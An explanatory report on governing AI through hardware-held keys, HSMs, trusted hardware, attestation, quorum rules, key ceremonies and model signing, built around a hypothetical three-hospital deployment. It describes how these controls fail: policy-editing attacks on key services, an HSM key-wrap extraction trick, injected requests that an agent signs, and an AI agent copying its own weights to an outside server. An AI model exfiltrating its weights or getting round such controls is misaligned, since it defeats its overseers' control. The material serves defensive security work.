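# Using hardware-held keys, regional data storage and federated computing to govern AI systems

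## What hardware-held keys, regional storage and federated clusters can control

A working AI system needs weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), data to work on, machines to do the arithmetic and often credentials (the passwords and signing keys that let it act in someone's name). The weights are usually the most valuable files, because anyone with a readable copy and enough computing power can run the model. An engineer can make any of these components depend on a cryptographic key, a secret number without which a file stays unreadable or a command has no effect. Whoever holds that key then has some control over the AI system, even if other people own the files and the machines.

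Several different arrangements use this idea. Developers encrypt their weights and release the key only to machines that pass a check. Hospitals and banks keep their records and the keys to them inside one country. Organisations that cannot pool their data share a task across federated compute, meaning separately owned clusters that each keep their own data and rules. Some researchers also want chip licences, which are signed, expiring permissions that a chip would check before running at full speed. Firms already sell products for the first three arrangements, but chip licences for governing AI are still only a design.

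### Keys, signatures and trusted hardware

Encryption scrambles a file so that only someone with the right key can read it. In the simplest kind, the same key scrambles and unscrambles the file. This suits large files such as a model's weights, but everyone who needs the file must have the same key, and any of them can pass the key on.

Public-key cryptography uses a matched pair of keys. The owner publishes the public key and keeps the private key secret. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, and only the holder of the private key can decrypt it. The holder can also use the private key to make a signature, a value that no one else can make and that anyone with the public key can check.

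A toy version of RSA, a widely used signature method, shows how the check works. A developer publishes the numbers 3 and 33 as a public key and keeps 7 as the private key. Before sending a model file, the developer computes its hash, a short fingerprint that in practice changes whenever the file changes. Suppose the hash is 2. To sign it, the developer raises 2 to the power 7, which gives 128, and divides by 33. The remainder, 29, is the signature. The customer receives the file and the signature, raises 29 to the power 3, which gives 24,389, and also divides by 33. The remainder is 2, which matches the hash the customer computes from the file, so the customer accepts it. If someone had altered the file on the way and its hash had become 5, it would not have matched the 2 from the signature, and the customer would have rejected the file. Anyone can work out the private key in this example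 because 33 is easy to factor into 3 and 11. Real RSA keys use numbers of more than 600 digits, which nobody has a practical method for factoring.

A valid signature proves that someone used the private key to sign exactly this file, but not that the file is good or that the person who ordered the signature had the right to order it.

All of this fails if the private key leaks, and on an ordinary computer, malware or a careless administrator can copy the key from memory. A hardware security module (HSM) is a tamper-resistant device that creates and uses secret keys without letting them out in readable form. Software sends it a hash and gets back a signature. The glossary entry *Hardware Security Module (HSM)* from NIST, the US standards agency, describes a physical device that safeguards keys and does the cryptographic processing. The Australian government's entry of the same name lists payment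 systems and digital identity among the common uses of HSMs.

An HSM can guard the key to a model but cannot run the model, which needs racks of processors and must have its weights in readable form while it works. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is meant to protect the weights during that time. It is a part of a processor whose memory should stay unreadable even to the machine's owner and operating system. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* explains that the processor encrypts data before storing them in memory and decrypts them only when a computation needs them. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design guide from a security company and the developer of the Claude models, a TEE also switches off debugging tools, which could otherwise expose the computation. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey,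 points out that customers must still trust the cloud provider to secure the hardware against physical attack.

Attestation is a signed report from hardware stating what it is and what software it has loaded. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues name three roles in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*. The attester is the machine that produces the evidence, the verifier compares the evidence with a policy, and the relying party decides what to do with the result. In one example, a healthcare system withholds patient records from a machine that cannot show it is in a good state. In another, a manufacturer puts an encrypted model on a customer's device and releases the decryption key only after the device passes attestation. The customer is treated as a possible attacker in this example, as is usual in AI licensing.

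RAND also uses "attestation" more loosely, for assurances about a model's fairness or performance, which need no special hardware. Hardware attestation also has limits. *Toward Secure AI at the Edge* (2026) warns that a hash reported by an untrusted application proves little, and that a trustworthy hash shows only what was true when it was measured.

### When a key gives control

A key gives its holder control over an AI system only if something the system needs will not work without that key. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) describes this idea as treating weights as copyable but useless without authorised hardware. A simple way to test any proposed control is to ask what would stop working if the key holder refused permission. A watermark in the weights fails this test because a thief can still run the model in private, though the watermark may help the owner prove the theft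 afterwards.

Controls that seem sound can also fail, most simply because a second copy exists. A developer may encrypt the weights but leave a readable backup on a training server. *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (2025) notes that trusted hardware secures the environment a model runs in, and that this protection ends once the model is somewhere else. *Toward Secure AI at the Edge* adds that revocation can cut off future updates and keys but cannot recall weights that someone has already extracted. Securing the weights of a given model version therefore provides strong control until they first leak, and almost no control afterwards.

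More people can also have use of a key than intended. Large organisations rarely share keys directly. They keep them in a key management service, which decrypts data on request for anyone its policy allows. Pattern Labs and Anthropic observe that reading the weights then depends on being authorised in that policy instead of "knowing the key". They describe an attacker who takes over the model owner's cloud administrator account, edits the policy and decrypts the weights without the key ever leaving the service. Key custody therefore has to cover who may order a key's use and who may change the policy, as well as who holds the key.

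Some designers have tried to make models that give correct answers only on a device that holds a secret key. *Toward Secure AI at the Edge* reports that later researchers recovered key information from one such model by studying its structure and weights and sending it queries, without reading the key from the device. Taalas, a chip company, builds a model permanently into silicon, which leaves no separate file to steal. But that alone doesn't let the seller control how the model is used after the sale, since the buyer has everything needed to run it.

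### Four needs, and who can refuse them

All the following sections use one invented example. A developer licenses a 400 GB model to three hospitals, one each in Germany, France and Poland. Each hospital has 50 machines and its own store of patient data. At each hospital, an AI agent (a model that can take actions through other software) prepares referrals to specialists. The specialists' clinics accept only signed referrals.

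| What the system needs | How it can depend on a key | Who can refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The 400 GB file is unreadable without a decryption key | The developer |
| Data | Each patient store has its own encryption key | The hospital that holds the key |
| Machines | Only machines on an approved list get the weights key; a future chip might also need a licence | The hospital as owner; the developer, through the list; a licence issuer, if such chips existed |
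| Credentials | A referral counts only with a valid signature | The hospital, or a doctor whose approval the signing service requires |

These refusals differ greatly in reach. The developer can shut out all 150 machines by withholding one kind of key, while the French hospital can close its patient store without affecting the German and Polish hospitals. Machines are what keys control least directly today. A server in a hospital basement runs whatever its owner loads, without anyone's permission, so the developer controls it almost entirely through the weights. Credentials give control only if other people check them, so the signing key controls nothing if the clinics accept unsigned referrals.

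Storing data in a particular region does not by itself prevent access from outside it. Data residency means storing data, and where required processing them, in a stated region. Data sovereignty concerns whose law and whose decisions govern the data, wherever they are. If the Polish hospital rents storage in Warsaw from an American company, the records are resident in Poland, but an American court may order the company to hand them over. The company can hand over only encrypted files if the hospital alone holds the key, but storing the records in Warsaw protects them much less if the company holds it.

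Computing power has similar layers. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) draws on work by Hawkins and colleagues that distinguishes where the machines are located, the provider's nationality and the chip vendor's nationality. A hospital can satisfy a data residency rule and still depend on a foreign provider and a foreign chip vendor.

Federated computing gives the hospitals another way to refuse. If they wanted to improve the model together without sending out patient records, each could train it on its own cluster and share only the resulting changes to the weights. A hospital that disliked the terms could withdraw its cluster and data, but it could not undo what the others had already learned from it.

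### Thieves, operators and the AI itself

People who propose these controls often call them "secure" without saying against whom. Protecting a system from thieves, restricting what its operator may do, and restricting what the AI may do are separate jobs, and a measure that does one well may do nothing for the others.

Encryption, HSM-held keys and TEEs mainly defend against theft, where someone with no right to the system tries to copy the weights or the patient data. They work best when the people running the machines are on the defender's side, since those people can lock doors, watch logs and replace a compromised server.

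The operator is harder to restrict because it is supposed to have access. In the example, the operator is the hospital, which has paid for the model and owns the building it runs in. Theft protection will not stop the hospital from using the model for a purpose its licence forbids. The developer can address this by releasing the weights key only to an approved version of the software, such as one that records use, and by letting the permission expire. A chip licence would serve the same purpose at the level of the chip. In both cases, the hardware has to withstand someone who can open the case and take their time, which is much harder than keeping out a stranger on the network.

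None of these controls determines what the AI agent does. A model inside a perfect TEE, with properly licensed weights, can still draft a harmful referral. The relevant control on the AI itself is its credentials, which determine what it can sign, send, buy or delete. *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* (Sambrook and Sovio, 2026) shows why putting the signing key in an HSM is not enough. The HSM prevents the agent from copying the key, but once the agent has a valid signing session, the hardware cannot distinguish a request that the operator wanted from one that an attacker planted in a document the agent read. Someone also has to set a rule that the agent cannot change. For instance, a doctor approves one exact referral, and the signing service rejects any document with a different hash.

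The jobs overlap in some cases. Defences against weight theft would apply to an AI agent that tried to copy its own weights to an outside server. A developer can also restrict the agent through the operator, by releasing the key to the weights only to software with limits on the agent built in. Withholding the weights altogether stops the thief, the hospital and the agent, but it prevents all the useful work too.

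Specialists seem to treat these as separate problems. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranked areas of work by importance, based on the views of more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society. Permission frameworks for AI agents came third, confidential computing (the use of TEEs) fourth, and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights eighth. The ranking reflects opinion, and the report discloses that some of its authors work for companies that sell security services or tools for overseeing agents. Still, the separate rankings suggest that securing a model's weights is not enough to control what an agent does.

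### What exists and what is still a proposal

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, April 2026) is the most systematic survey of readiness. Ansari, of the University of Chester, sorted 20 mechanisms for governing AI through its hardware into four tiers. The mechanisms include export controls and inspections as well as keys.

| Tier | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Working prototypes or production systems exist | Cloud companies cutting off customers; export controls; physical inspection |
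| Near-term | Needs engineering but no fundamental research | Identity checks on cloud customers; software that estimates a chip's location; attestation built on commercial TEEs |
| Requires R&D | Plausible, but with no working prototype | Counting a chip's operations on the chip; cryptographic proof of how someone trained a model; off-switches in hardware |
| Speculative | A concept with no clear route to building it | Training runs that start only when several parties have signed |

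Six of the 20 mechanisms appear in two tiers because an easy version and a hard version share a name. Attestation is near-term on today's commercial hardware but needs research if it must resist a state with physical access to the chips. Compute licensing is deployable if it means filing a report but needs research if the chip has to enforce it. If a policy paper recommends "attestation" or "licensing" without specifying the version, readers can't tell whether a regulator could use it now or whether it has yet to be built.

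Overall, Ansari finds that the mechanisms most needed to verify an international treaty are also the least mature. Four of the six parts of the treaty core require R&D: on-chip metering, proof of training, hardware off-switches and a tamper-proof companion processor that would record what a chip does. Of the other two, inspection is possible now, and Ansari's summary table puts supply-chain controls in the near-term tier. Ansari cites an estimate by Aarne and colleagues that on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to 4 years to develop, and another 4 years to reach enough of the world's chips. The maturity ratings are Ansari's own reading of published work, with the more cautious view adopted where sources disagreed. Secret work at chip firms or intelligence agencies could be further along.

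The outlook is better for the three hospitals. In the September follow-up, *Beyond Training*, Ansari rated 20 controls on models in use and found commercial technology in production for 15. All four providers surveyed offered some way to restrict the region where a model runs and some form of permissions for agents. Two cryptographically signed tool calls or the reasoning behind them. Ansari rated attestation of a model running inside a TEE as only near-term, because none of the four offered it through its ordinary model service. A production rating means only that the underlying product exists. No control on the list was adequate against a highly capable state running the model itself.

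Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, think inspectors, cameras and, in the worst case, cutting the power could control every declared data centre, even before on-chip methods are finished. They expect a treaty to fail first at finding undeclared data centres, as dangerous models come to need less computing power. Satellites can reliably spot a site with around 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips unless someone is hiding it, but a hundred of those chips fit in an unremarkable 12-metre container. If the container's owner already has readable weights, withholding a key would not stop them from running the model.

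## Setting up the keys: who holds them, how many must agree, and how an HSM guards them

The developer in the running example wants 150 hospital machines to depend on its permission. It has to sort out the keys before it hands over any files, because a key has no power over readable copies that already exist. The place to begin is a list of powers, meaning everything a person could do with a key that somebody else might want to refuse. One way to divide them looks like this:

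| Power | Key | Where it sits | Who must agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the developer's other signing keys | Developer's root key | An HSM in a safe, switched off | 3 of 5 holders |
| Change the list of approved machines and software | Policy-signing key | An HSM at the developer's office | 3 of 5 holders |
| Approve a model version | Model-signing key | The same HSM | 2 of 5 holders |
| Release weights to a hospital | One wrapping key per hospital | An HSM that is always online | Nobody each time; software follows the signed list |
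| Open a patient store | The hospital's data key | The hospital's choice | The hospital |
| Sign a referral | The hospital's referral key | The hospital's HSM | A doctor, for each referral |

Software releases the weights automatically, because machines restart at night and a hospital can't wait for three people to approve each release with their smart cards. The holders decide earlier, when they sign the list that the software follows. Each signing power also gets its own key. If one key signed both models and policies, an engineer with permission to sign a model could also sign a new list of machines.

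### The key hierarchy

The developer's signing keys form a tree with the root key at the top. The root key only signs certificates, which are short statements listing the public halves of the model-signing and policy-signing keys and their expiry dates. The 150 machines store only the root's public key. When a new model arrives, a machine uses the root's public key to check the certificate, then uses the model-signing key listed there to check the model. If the developer needs a new model-signing key, the holders take the root key out of its safe and use it to certify the new key, so nobody has to visit the hospitals.

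The weights need a separate branch of keys. HSMs suit small operations, so the developer's server gets a random 256-bit data key from the HSM, encrypts the 400 GB file with it and erases its own copy of the key. The HSM encrypts the data key under a wrapping key that never leaves the device, and only this wrapped copy is kept. It takes up about 40 bytes and can be stored beside the file. With a different wrapping key for each hospital, the developer can deny the French hospital access without affecting the other two. All three wrapping keys protect the same weights, though, so a leak at any one hospital exposes the weights used by all three.

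The hospitals' keys should be in their own certificate trees, separate from the developer's. If the clinics trusted the developer's root, the developer could certify a referral key for itself and sign referrals that no doctor had seen.

*Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024) recommends encrypting stored weights, outputs and logs and keeping the keys in an HSM "for later on-demand decryption". The US National Security Agency wrote this guidance with two other US agencies and the cyber agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. The guidance also recommends storing the keys for archived releases apart from the encrypted copies, so that an intruder doesn't find both in one place, and limiting access to the weights to a few privileged users under two-person control. It is meant for organisations that run models someone else developed, which in this example are the hospitals, although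 the developer has more to lose from a theft.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a draft standard for AI laboratories that expect attacks from the most capable states, with attack budgets of up to $1 billion. It would require two authorised people to approve sensitive operations on the keys that protect the most capable models, with software or split keys enforcing the rule. The AI chips would also hold keys in a secure element that the host computer cannot read. The draft is version 0.1, and the standard is aimed at 2028 or 2029.

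### How an HSM enforces non-export and a quorum

An HSM accepts only a narrow set of commands. When it generates a key, it gives outside software a label to use in later requests instead of the key itself. If the key's creator marks it as non-extractable, no command can read it out, and a properly designed HSM gives nobody a way to remove the mark later. In the better-protected models, opening the case triggers a circuit that erases the keys.

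A careless configuration can undo these protections. HSMs can usually export one key encrypted, or "wrapped", under another, which is useful for backups. Jolyon Clulow showed in 2003 how a user could abuse this through PKCS #11, a common programming interface for HSMs. The user exports key A encrypted under key B, then asks the HSM to decrypt the result with key B as if it were ordinary data. The HSM returns key A in readable form. Operators can prevent this by marking valuable keys as non-extractable and never letting one key both wrap other keys and decrypt data. An auditor can check this by listing the permitted uses of every key.

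For a quorum, each holder has a smart card with its own private key and a PIN. Someone submits a request, such as signing a particular certificate with the root key. The HSM supplies a fresh random number, and each holder's card signs the request together with that number, so nobody can reuse an earlier approval. Once the HSM has verified signatures from three different cards, it carries out the request. The root key stays whole inside the HSM throughout.

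In some products, a quorum of three holders approves one exact operation. In others, the quorum opens a session in which a single operator can order any number of signatures. Sambrook and Sovio found the same gap in AI agents' signing sessions. The rule for changing the quorum matters just as much, because an administrator who can reduce 3-of-5 to 1-of-5 alone can remove the need for holders to agree.

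### Splitting the key itself

Secret sharing divides the key into shares, and a person with too few shares cannot compute the key, so no device has to count approvals. Adi Shamir published the standard method in 1979.

Suppose the secret is 11, and any three of five holders should be able to recover it. The dealer, who splits the secret, picks two random numbers, here 5 and 2, and writes down the curve f(x) = 11 + 5x + 2x². The dealer then gives holder 1 the remainder when f(1) is divided by 31, holder 2 the remainder when f(2) is divided by 31, and so on. The five shares are 18, 29, 13, 1 and 24.

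Three points are enough to determine a curve of this kind, and the secret is its value at x = 0. For holders 1, 2 and 3, that value is always 3f(1) − 3f(2) + f(3). They compute 54 − 87 + 13 = −20, then add 31 to bring the result into the range 0 to 30, which gives 11. Holders 2, 3 and 4 use the multipliers 6, −8 and 3. They compute 174 − 104 + 3 = 73, then subtract 31 twice, which also gives 11.

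Two holders together learn nothing about the secret. Holders 1 and 2 can calculate 54 − 87 = −33, which is 29 modulo 31, so they know the secret is 29 plus holder 3's share. That share could be any number from 0 to 30, so the secret could be too.

The key is vulnerable when three holders combine their shares, because some computer then holds the whole key and malware on it can take a copy. The dealer also knew the whole key at the start. The basic scheme doesn't expose cheating either. If holder 3 submits 14 instead of 13, the sum gives 12, and the arithmetic doesn't show who lied.

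Threshold signing never rebuilds the key. In the earlier toy RSA example, the private key was 7 and the signature on the hash 2 was 29. Here, the key is split between two holders, one with 3 and the other with 4. The first computes 2³ = 8 and the second computes 2⁴ = 16. Anyone can multiply these results to get 128, which leaves the same signature, 29, after division by 33. Neither holder reveals their part of the key. Real protocols use large random parts and usually check that each holder computed honestly. They can also use Shamir's curves to allow rules such as 3-of-5.

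An HSM quorum is convenient for routine signing inside one organisation. Secret sharing suits backups, which people should rarely need. Threshold signing makes most sense when several organisations or governments don't want to trust one another's hardware. None of these methods protects the weights once a machine is running the model.

### How many holders must agree

A higher quorum makes theft harder and lockout more likely. Suppose five people hold cards for the root key. Each is unreachable 10% of the time, and each has a 5% chance of falling under an attacker's control, through theft, bribery or threats, over whatever period the developer is planning for. A 3-of-5 rule works when exactly three, exactly four or all five holders are reachable:

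10 × 0.9³ × 0.1² + 5 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1 + 0.9⁵ = 0.073 + 0.328 + 0.590 = 0.991

The 10 and the 5 are the numbers of possible groups of three and four holders. Replacing 0.9 with 0.05 and 0.1 with 0.95 gives the chance that an attacker controls at least three holders, about 0.0012.

| Rule | Holders can act | Attacker can act |
|---|---|---|
| 1-of-5 | 99.999% | 22.6% |
| 2-of-5 | 99.95% | 2.3% |
| 3-of-5 | 99.1% | 0.12% |
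| 4-of-5 | 91.9% | 0.003% |
| 5-of-5 | 59.0% | 0.00003% |

A 5-of-5 rule fails on two days out of five, and one permanently lost card locks the key for good. For two-person control, the relevant row is 2-of-5. The probability that two named people are both compromised is only 0.25%, but the risk is nine times as high if any two people from a pool of five can authorize an action. Thiergart and colleagues partly address this by requiring at least one specially vetted custodian in every pair that handles weights.

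The developer can also require fewer key holders to pause a release than to approve one. If any one of the five holders can pause a release (a 1-of-5 rule), someone can nearly always stop one that looks wrong, which matters because stolen weights can't be recovered. But an attacker who controls any one holder can then interrupt the hospitals' service.

All these figures assume that the holders fail independently, which colleagues seldom do. If each holder's risk of compromise is still 5%, but one percentage point of it comes from something they share, such as an IT department that manages all their laptops, the chance of capture under 3-of-5 rises from 0.12% to about 1.1%. A stricter quorum barely helps, because the shared failure compromises all five holders at once, and even 5-of-5 stays at about 1%. Availability also falls. If each holder is still absent 10% of the time, but two of those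 ten percentage points come from events that keep everyone away, 3-of-5 works 97.5% of the time, and the holders are locked out nearly three times as often as before.

Both problems have occurred. ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the internet's naming system, needs three of seven officers to unlock the HSMs that hold the system's root key. In April 2020 the pandemic stopped most of them from travelling. Some sent their safe-deposit keys to ICANN's staff, and ICANN signed enough material in one session to last nine months instead of the usual three months. In February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit even though several people had to approve the transfer. The approvers all viewed it through the same web interface, which the thieves had altered.

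So the developer should choose holders who work in different departments and places, use different equipment to read what they approve, and have no common manager who could order three of them to sign. Somebody outside the company could also hold a card, but one card in a 3-of-5 rule gives no veto, since any three of the other four holders can approve without it. If the outsider must always be one of the three, the rule works only 89.7% of the time, but the risk of capture falls to 0.07%.

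### The ceremony, and what follows it

Nothing about a finished key shows whether somebody copied it on the day it was made. The only evidence is what people saw, and that is why organisations generate important keys in a key ceremony, a scripted meeting with witnesses. For the developer's root, the script might run as follows:

1. The witnesses compare the HSM's serial number and seals with the delivery papers, and the operator shows them the firmware version.
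2. Working on a computer with no network connection, the operator sets the 3-of-5 rule. Each holder enrols a card and chooses a PIN in private.
3. Three holders approve the command to generate the root key. The HSM outputs the public half.
4. Everyone writes the hash of the public key in their own copy of the script. The hospitals will later compare this hash with the one on their machines.
5. Three holders approve the certificates for the model-signing and policy-signing keys.
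6. The operator makes an encrypted backup and restores it on a second HSM to prove that it works.
7. Everyone signs the record, including a note of anything that departed from the script.

The backup needs as much protection as the original. A second HSM in another city can hold the encrypted copy, while five people hold Shamir shares of the key that decrypts it. If a manager keeps all five shares in one envelope, anyone who obtains the envelope and the encrypted copy can get around the 3-of-5 rule on the main device.

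The HSM should log every use of a key and send the log to a system that the HSM's administrators cannot edit. The log is useful when someone compares it with a separate record of what the developer meant to sign. For example, if it shows twelve model signatures in a year when the developer released eleven versions, someone has to explain the extra signature.

Keys also need replacing on a schedule and whenever something goes wrong. Replacing a wrapping key takes little computation, because the HSM re-encrypts only the 32-byte data key and not the 400 GB file. But this doesn't protect the file if the data key itself has leaked. Replacing shares when a holder leaves has a similar limit. In the toy example, the dealer could draw a new curve through 11 and hand out new shares, but any three people who had kept their old ones could still recover 11. The remaining holders have to destroy their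 old shares, or the developer has to change the key.

### Where the HSM should be

If the developer keeps the HSM on its own premises, no outside company can switch it off. The developer then needs guards, spare devices and staff who can restore them. It also needs a second site, because a fire in the only machine room would stop the hospitals from reloading the model.

A cloud provider takes over most of that work. With a dedicated cloud HSM, the customer creates the user accounts, and the system is designed so that the provider's staff cannot use the keys, although they can still disconnect the device. A shared key management service is cheaper and often uses HSMs, but it is vulnerable to the policy-editing attack that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe.

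Paying a third party to hold the HSM makes sense when somebody doesn't trust the developer. The hospitals might fear a sudden cut-off, or a regulator might want to be sure that no unapproved version goes out. The contract should say when the third party can refuse to sign, because one that has to sign whatever the developer sends adds delay but no control. It should also settle who receives the key if the third party goes bankrupt. All sides should know which country's courts could order the key's use, and the same question arises with customer-held keys for patient data.

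For this example, it seems sensible to keep the root in two safes on the developer's own sites and the wrapping keys in dedicated cloud HSMs in at least two locations, because the hospitals need the wrapping keys at any hour.

### What an HSM certificate covers

Buyers can't easily inspect the inside of an HSM, so they rely on certification. FIPS 140-3 is the current US and Canadian standard for cryptographic modules, which may be devices or pure software. Independent laboratories test the modules, and the two governments' validation programme reviews the results.

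The standard has four levels. Level 1 requires approved algorithms, implemented correctly, but little physical protection. Level 2 adds seals or coatings that show tampering. At Level 3 the module must identify individual operators and erase its unprotected keys when someone opens a cover. Level 4 adds protection against attacks from any side and against abnormal voltages and temperatures. The security vendor Encryption Consulting notes that FIPS 140-3 kept the four levels of its predecessor, FIPS 140-2, and added tests at the higher levels for non-invasive attacks, such as reading secrets from a chip's power use.

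The label "FIPS 140-3 validated" can describe either a software library or a Level 4 device. For example, the register of NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* (2016) includes the Go Cryptographic Module, a software library validated at Level 1 until November 2031. Its record marks physical security as not applicable and gives no assurance about keys that users load from outside. An auditor should therefore ask for the certificate number and check the level, the exact firmware version and the caveats. Thiergart and colleagues specify at least Level 3 for the devices that encrypt traffic between an AI laboratory's sites. They also want two such devices in series from different suppliers, so that one manufacturer's mistake doesn't expose the traffic.

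FIPS 140-2 certificates have just moved to a historical list. NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Transition Effort* set the date as 21 September 2026, though its timetable gives the 22nd. Ivezic (2026), in *FIPS 140-2 Sunset*, reported the change on the 21st. The devices still work, and NIST still supports buying and using them for existing systems. Replacements are slow to arrive. In July 2026 FedRAMP, the US government's programme for approving cloud services, counted 285 modules in active review and another 234 in laboratory testing. It told waiting providers that they could move early to a module still awaiting its certificate or stay on a historical one, but should record either choice as a risk. The hospitals in Germany, France and Poland aren't bound by US rules, but may well buy the same devices.

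### Flawed hardware and loose rules

Certified hardware can still be defective. 808bits' *FIPS 140-3 is not a security guarantee, and auditors know it* (2026) lists several flaws in validated modules, including ROCA, which researchers disclosed in 2017. ROCA affected code that Infineon supplied for generating RSA keys on its security chips. The code chose prime numbers from too narrow a set, so an attacker could work out some private keys from the public ones. Blocking key export did not prevent this, because the attacker needed only the public key. Infineon corrected the code, but owners still had to replace the keys they had already generated with it. Yubico, which used the chips in its YubiKey security keys, offered affected customers new devices.

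In another case, the tests that FIPS requires caused the flaw. Some certified YubiKeys ran their self-tests at start-up and left predictable data behind, which the devices then used in place of fresh random numbers. For a while, the certified model was weaker than the ordinary one. Yubico corrected the firmware in 2019 and replaced the devices, since owners could not update them.

An organisation with a root key and a rehearsed ceremony can recover from flaws like these by issuing new signing keys, provided the root key was not made on the faulty device. Loose rules about who may order a signature are harder to notice, because every signature made under them is valid. KTSecure's *"We use an HSM" and that's where most signing security stops* reports that manufacturers often have a sound HSM but have not defined the key holders' duties, and hold ceremonies informally or not at all. In some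 cases nobody routinely reads the log. One large British car manufacturer already had most of its HSM equipment when KTSecure arrived, and almost all of KTSecure's work went into policies, key holders' roles, records and procedures.

KTSecure sells this kind of help and gives no figures, so we can't tell from its account how common the problem is. The account is plausible, though, because certification laboratories do not examine the software that calls the HSM, the people with operator cards or the ceremony that created the first keys, as 808bits points out. According to an HSM vendor's sales engineer cited in the same article, over 90% of customers who buy FIPS-enabled HSMs run them with FIPS mode off. That is one salesperson's estimate, but it is a good reason to check the configuration as well as the certificate.

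At the Polish hospital, this failure might mean that any of 40 IT staff could order a signature with the referral key, even though the key has never left its HSM. To check for this, an auditor can pick ten entries from the signing log and ask who approved each one, then ask someone who left the team last year to try their old card.

### Moving to post-quantum signatures

The biggest key replacement now under way is the switch to post-quantum algorithms. RSA and elliptic-curve signatures, the two most common kinds, depend on mathematical problems that a large quantum computer could solve. NIST has standardised replacements, including ML-DSA for signatures and ML-KEM for agreeing on encryption keys.

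The move became more urgent this month. On 2 December the NSA (2026) told the owners and suppliers of US national security systems to speed up immediately, citing both quantum computers and AI companies' discoveries about cryptography already in use. Three days later Anthropic (2026) said in a joint statement with OpenAI that, while testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. In *Feds*, Matishak and Martin (2026) quote US agencies as saying that the discoveries pose no "immediate and widespread threat".

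Neither the companies nor the agencies have said which algorithms are weak. *Why the NSA wants you to hurry* (Hurst, 2026) reports that the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda thinks the widely used 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than people believed, because the NSA's advisory lists them for operators to find but still allows a larger curve and RSA for root keys. Hurst is less sure, because the agency's earlier guidance already preferred the larger curve and RSA. They agree on what to do next, so the developer doesn't need to wait until the question is settled.

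Keys that are hard to change should move to quantum-resistant algorithms first. The NSA singles out the signatures that protect firmware and the root keys built into hardware, because an owner may have to replace the whole device to change them. A new HSM or server should therefore support ML-DSA from the start and have spare memory. At the strength the NSA requires, an ML-DSA signature takes up 4,627 bytes, compared with 96 for the elliptic-curve signature it replaces.

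Quantum computers threaten the encrypted weights file less than the delivery of its key, because known quantum attacks leave a 256-bit symmetric key with plenty of margin. Someone could record the encrypted file and the exchange that carries the data key today, then decrypt both once quantum computers can break the older public-key method. Hurst recommends adding ML-KEM now to any traffic that must stay secret for years, and patient records qualify.

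Anyone who needs certified post-quantum products has few to choose from. Hurst (2026), in *When can regulated systems move to post-quantum cryptography?*, counted 854 FIPS 140-3 records in December 2026, of which only 14 covered ML-DSA, eight for software and six for HSMs. OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library, released its post-quantum algorithms in April 2025 and waited about 19 months for the certificate.

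Deadlines for moving to quantum-resistant encryption vary. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) points to a 1 January deadline under the NSA's list of required algorithms. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their systems in the first half of 2027. The UK's cyber agency still advises most organisations to take a measured approach and to finish the most important work by the start of 2031.

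Adding a post-quantum root is easier for the developer than removing the old one. Hurst explains that a machine that trusts both roots is still exposed if an attacker can forge signatures under the old one. All 150 machines therefore have to stop trusting the old root, because even one server missed in Poland would still accept a forged model.

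## Signing models and code so that only approved versions run

Once all 150 machines trust the right root key, they can use it to check every model that arrives. In the earlier toy example, the developer signed the hash of a single file, but a real model is a folder, and the machines have to check everything in it. The 400 GB of weights might come as 20 files of 20 GB each, along with a configuration file that describes the network's shape, a tokenizer that turns text into the numbers the model takes as input, and often some Python code.

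### From a folder to a signature

The main open format for this job is OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), from the Open Source Security Foundation. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a manifest, which is a list of every file with its hash, and one signature that covers the whole list. For the developer and the hospitals, the procedure looks like this:

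1. The developer's build server hashes every file in the folder and writes the file names and hashes into the manifest.
2. Two of the five holders approve, and the HSM signs the manifest with the model-signing key.
3. The developer publishes the signature as a separate file next to the model.
4. Each hospital machine checks the signature, and checks that the signing key has a certificate from the developer's root.
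5. The machine hashes the files on its own disk and compares each result with the manifest.
6. It loads the model if everything matches, and otherwise refuses and raises an alarm.

The HSM signs only the short manifest, so the computers that hash the files do most of the work. At 2 GB per second, hashing 400 GB takes 200 seconds. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), guidance from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends hashing each file separately in larger models so that a computer can process several at once. It also suggests splitting extremely large files into portions.

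Suppose someone alters one number in weight file 7. The manifest gives a hash beginning 4f1c for that file, but the machine now computes one beginning b902, so it refuses to load the model. The attacker can try to cover this up:

| What the attacker does | What the machine finds |
|---|---|
| Changes weight file 7 | The file's hash doesn't match the manifest |
| Also corrects the hash in the manifest | The developer's signature doesn't match the manifest |
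| Also signs the new manifest with another key | The key has no certificate from the developer's root |
| Replaces the whole folder with last year's signed release | Nothing wrong, unless the machine also checks the version |

The signature check covers small files as strictly as large ones. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) describes a test on one of IBM's Granite models. The tester signed the model's folder, then deleted the configuration file without changing the weights, and verification failed.

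Google (2025) recommends checking a model's signature when someone uploads it, when someone selects it for deployment and before any further training. Ideally, CoSAI would add a check just before the model is loaded from disk into memory. That check matters most to the hospitals, because a machine that checks the folder on Monday and loads it on Friday will miss a change made on Wednesday. The safest loader hashes the same bytes it reads into memory.

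### What the manifest should cover

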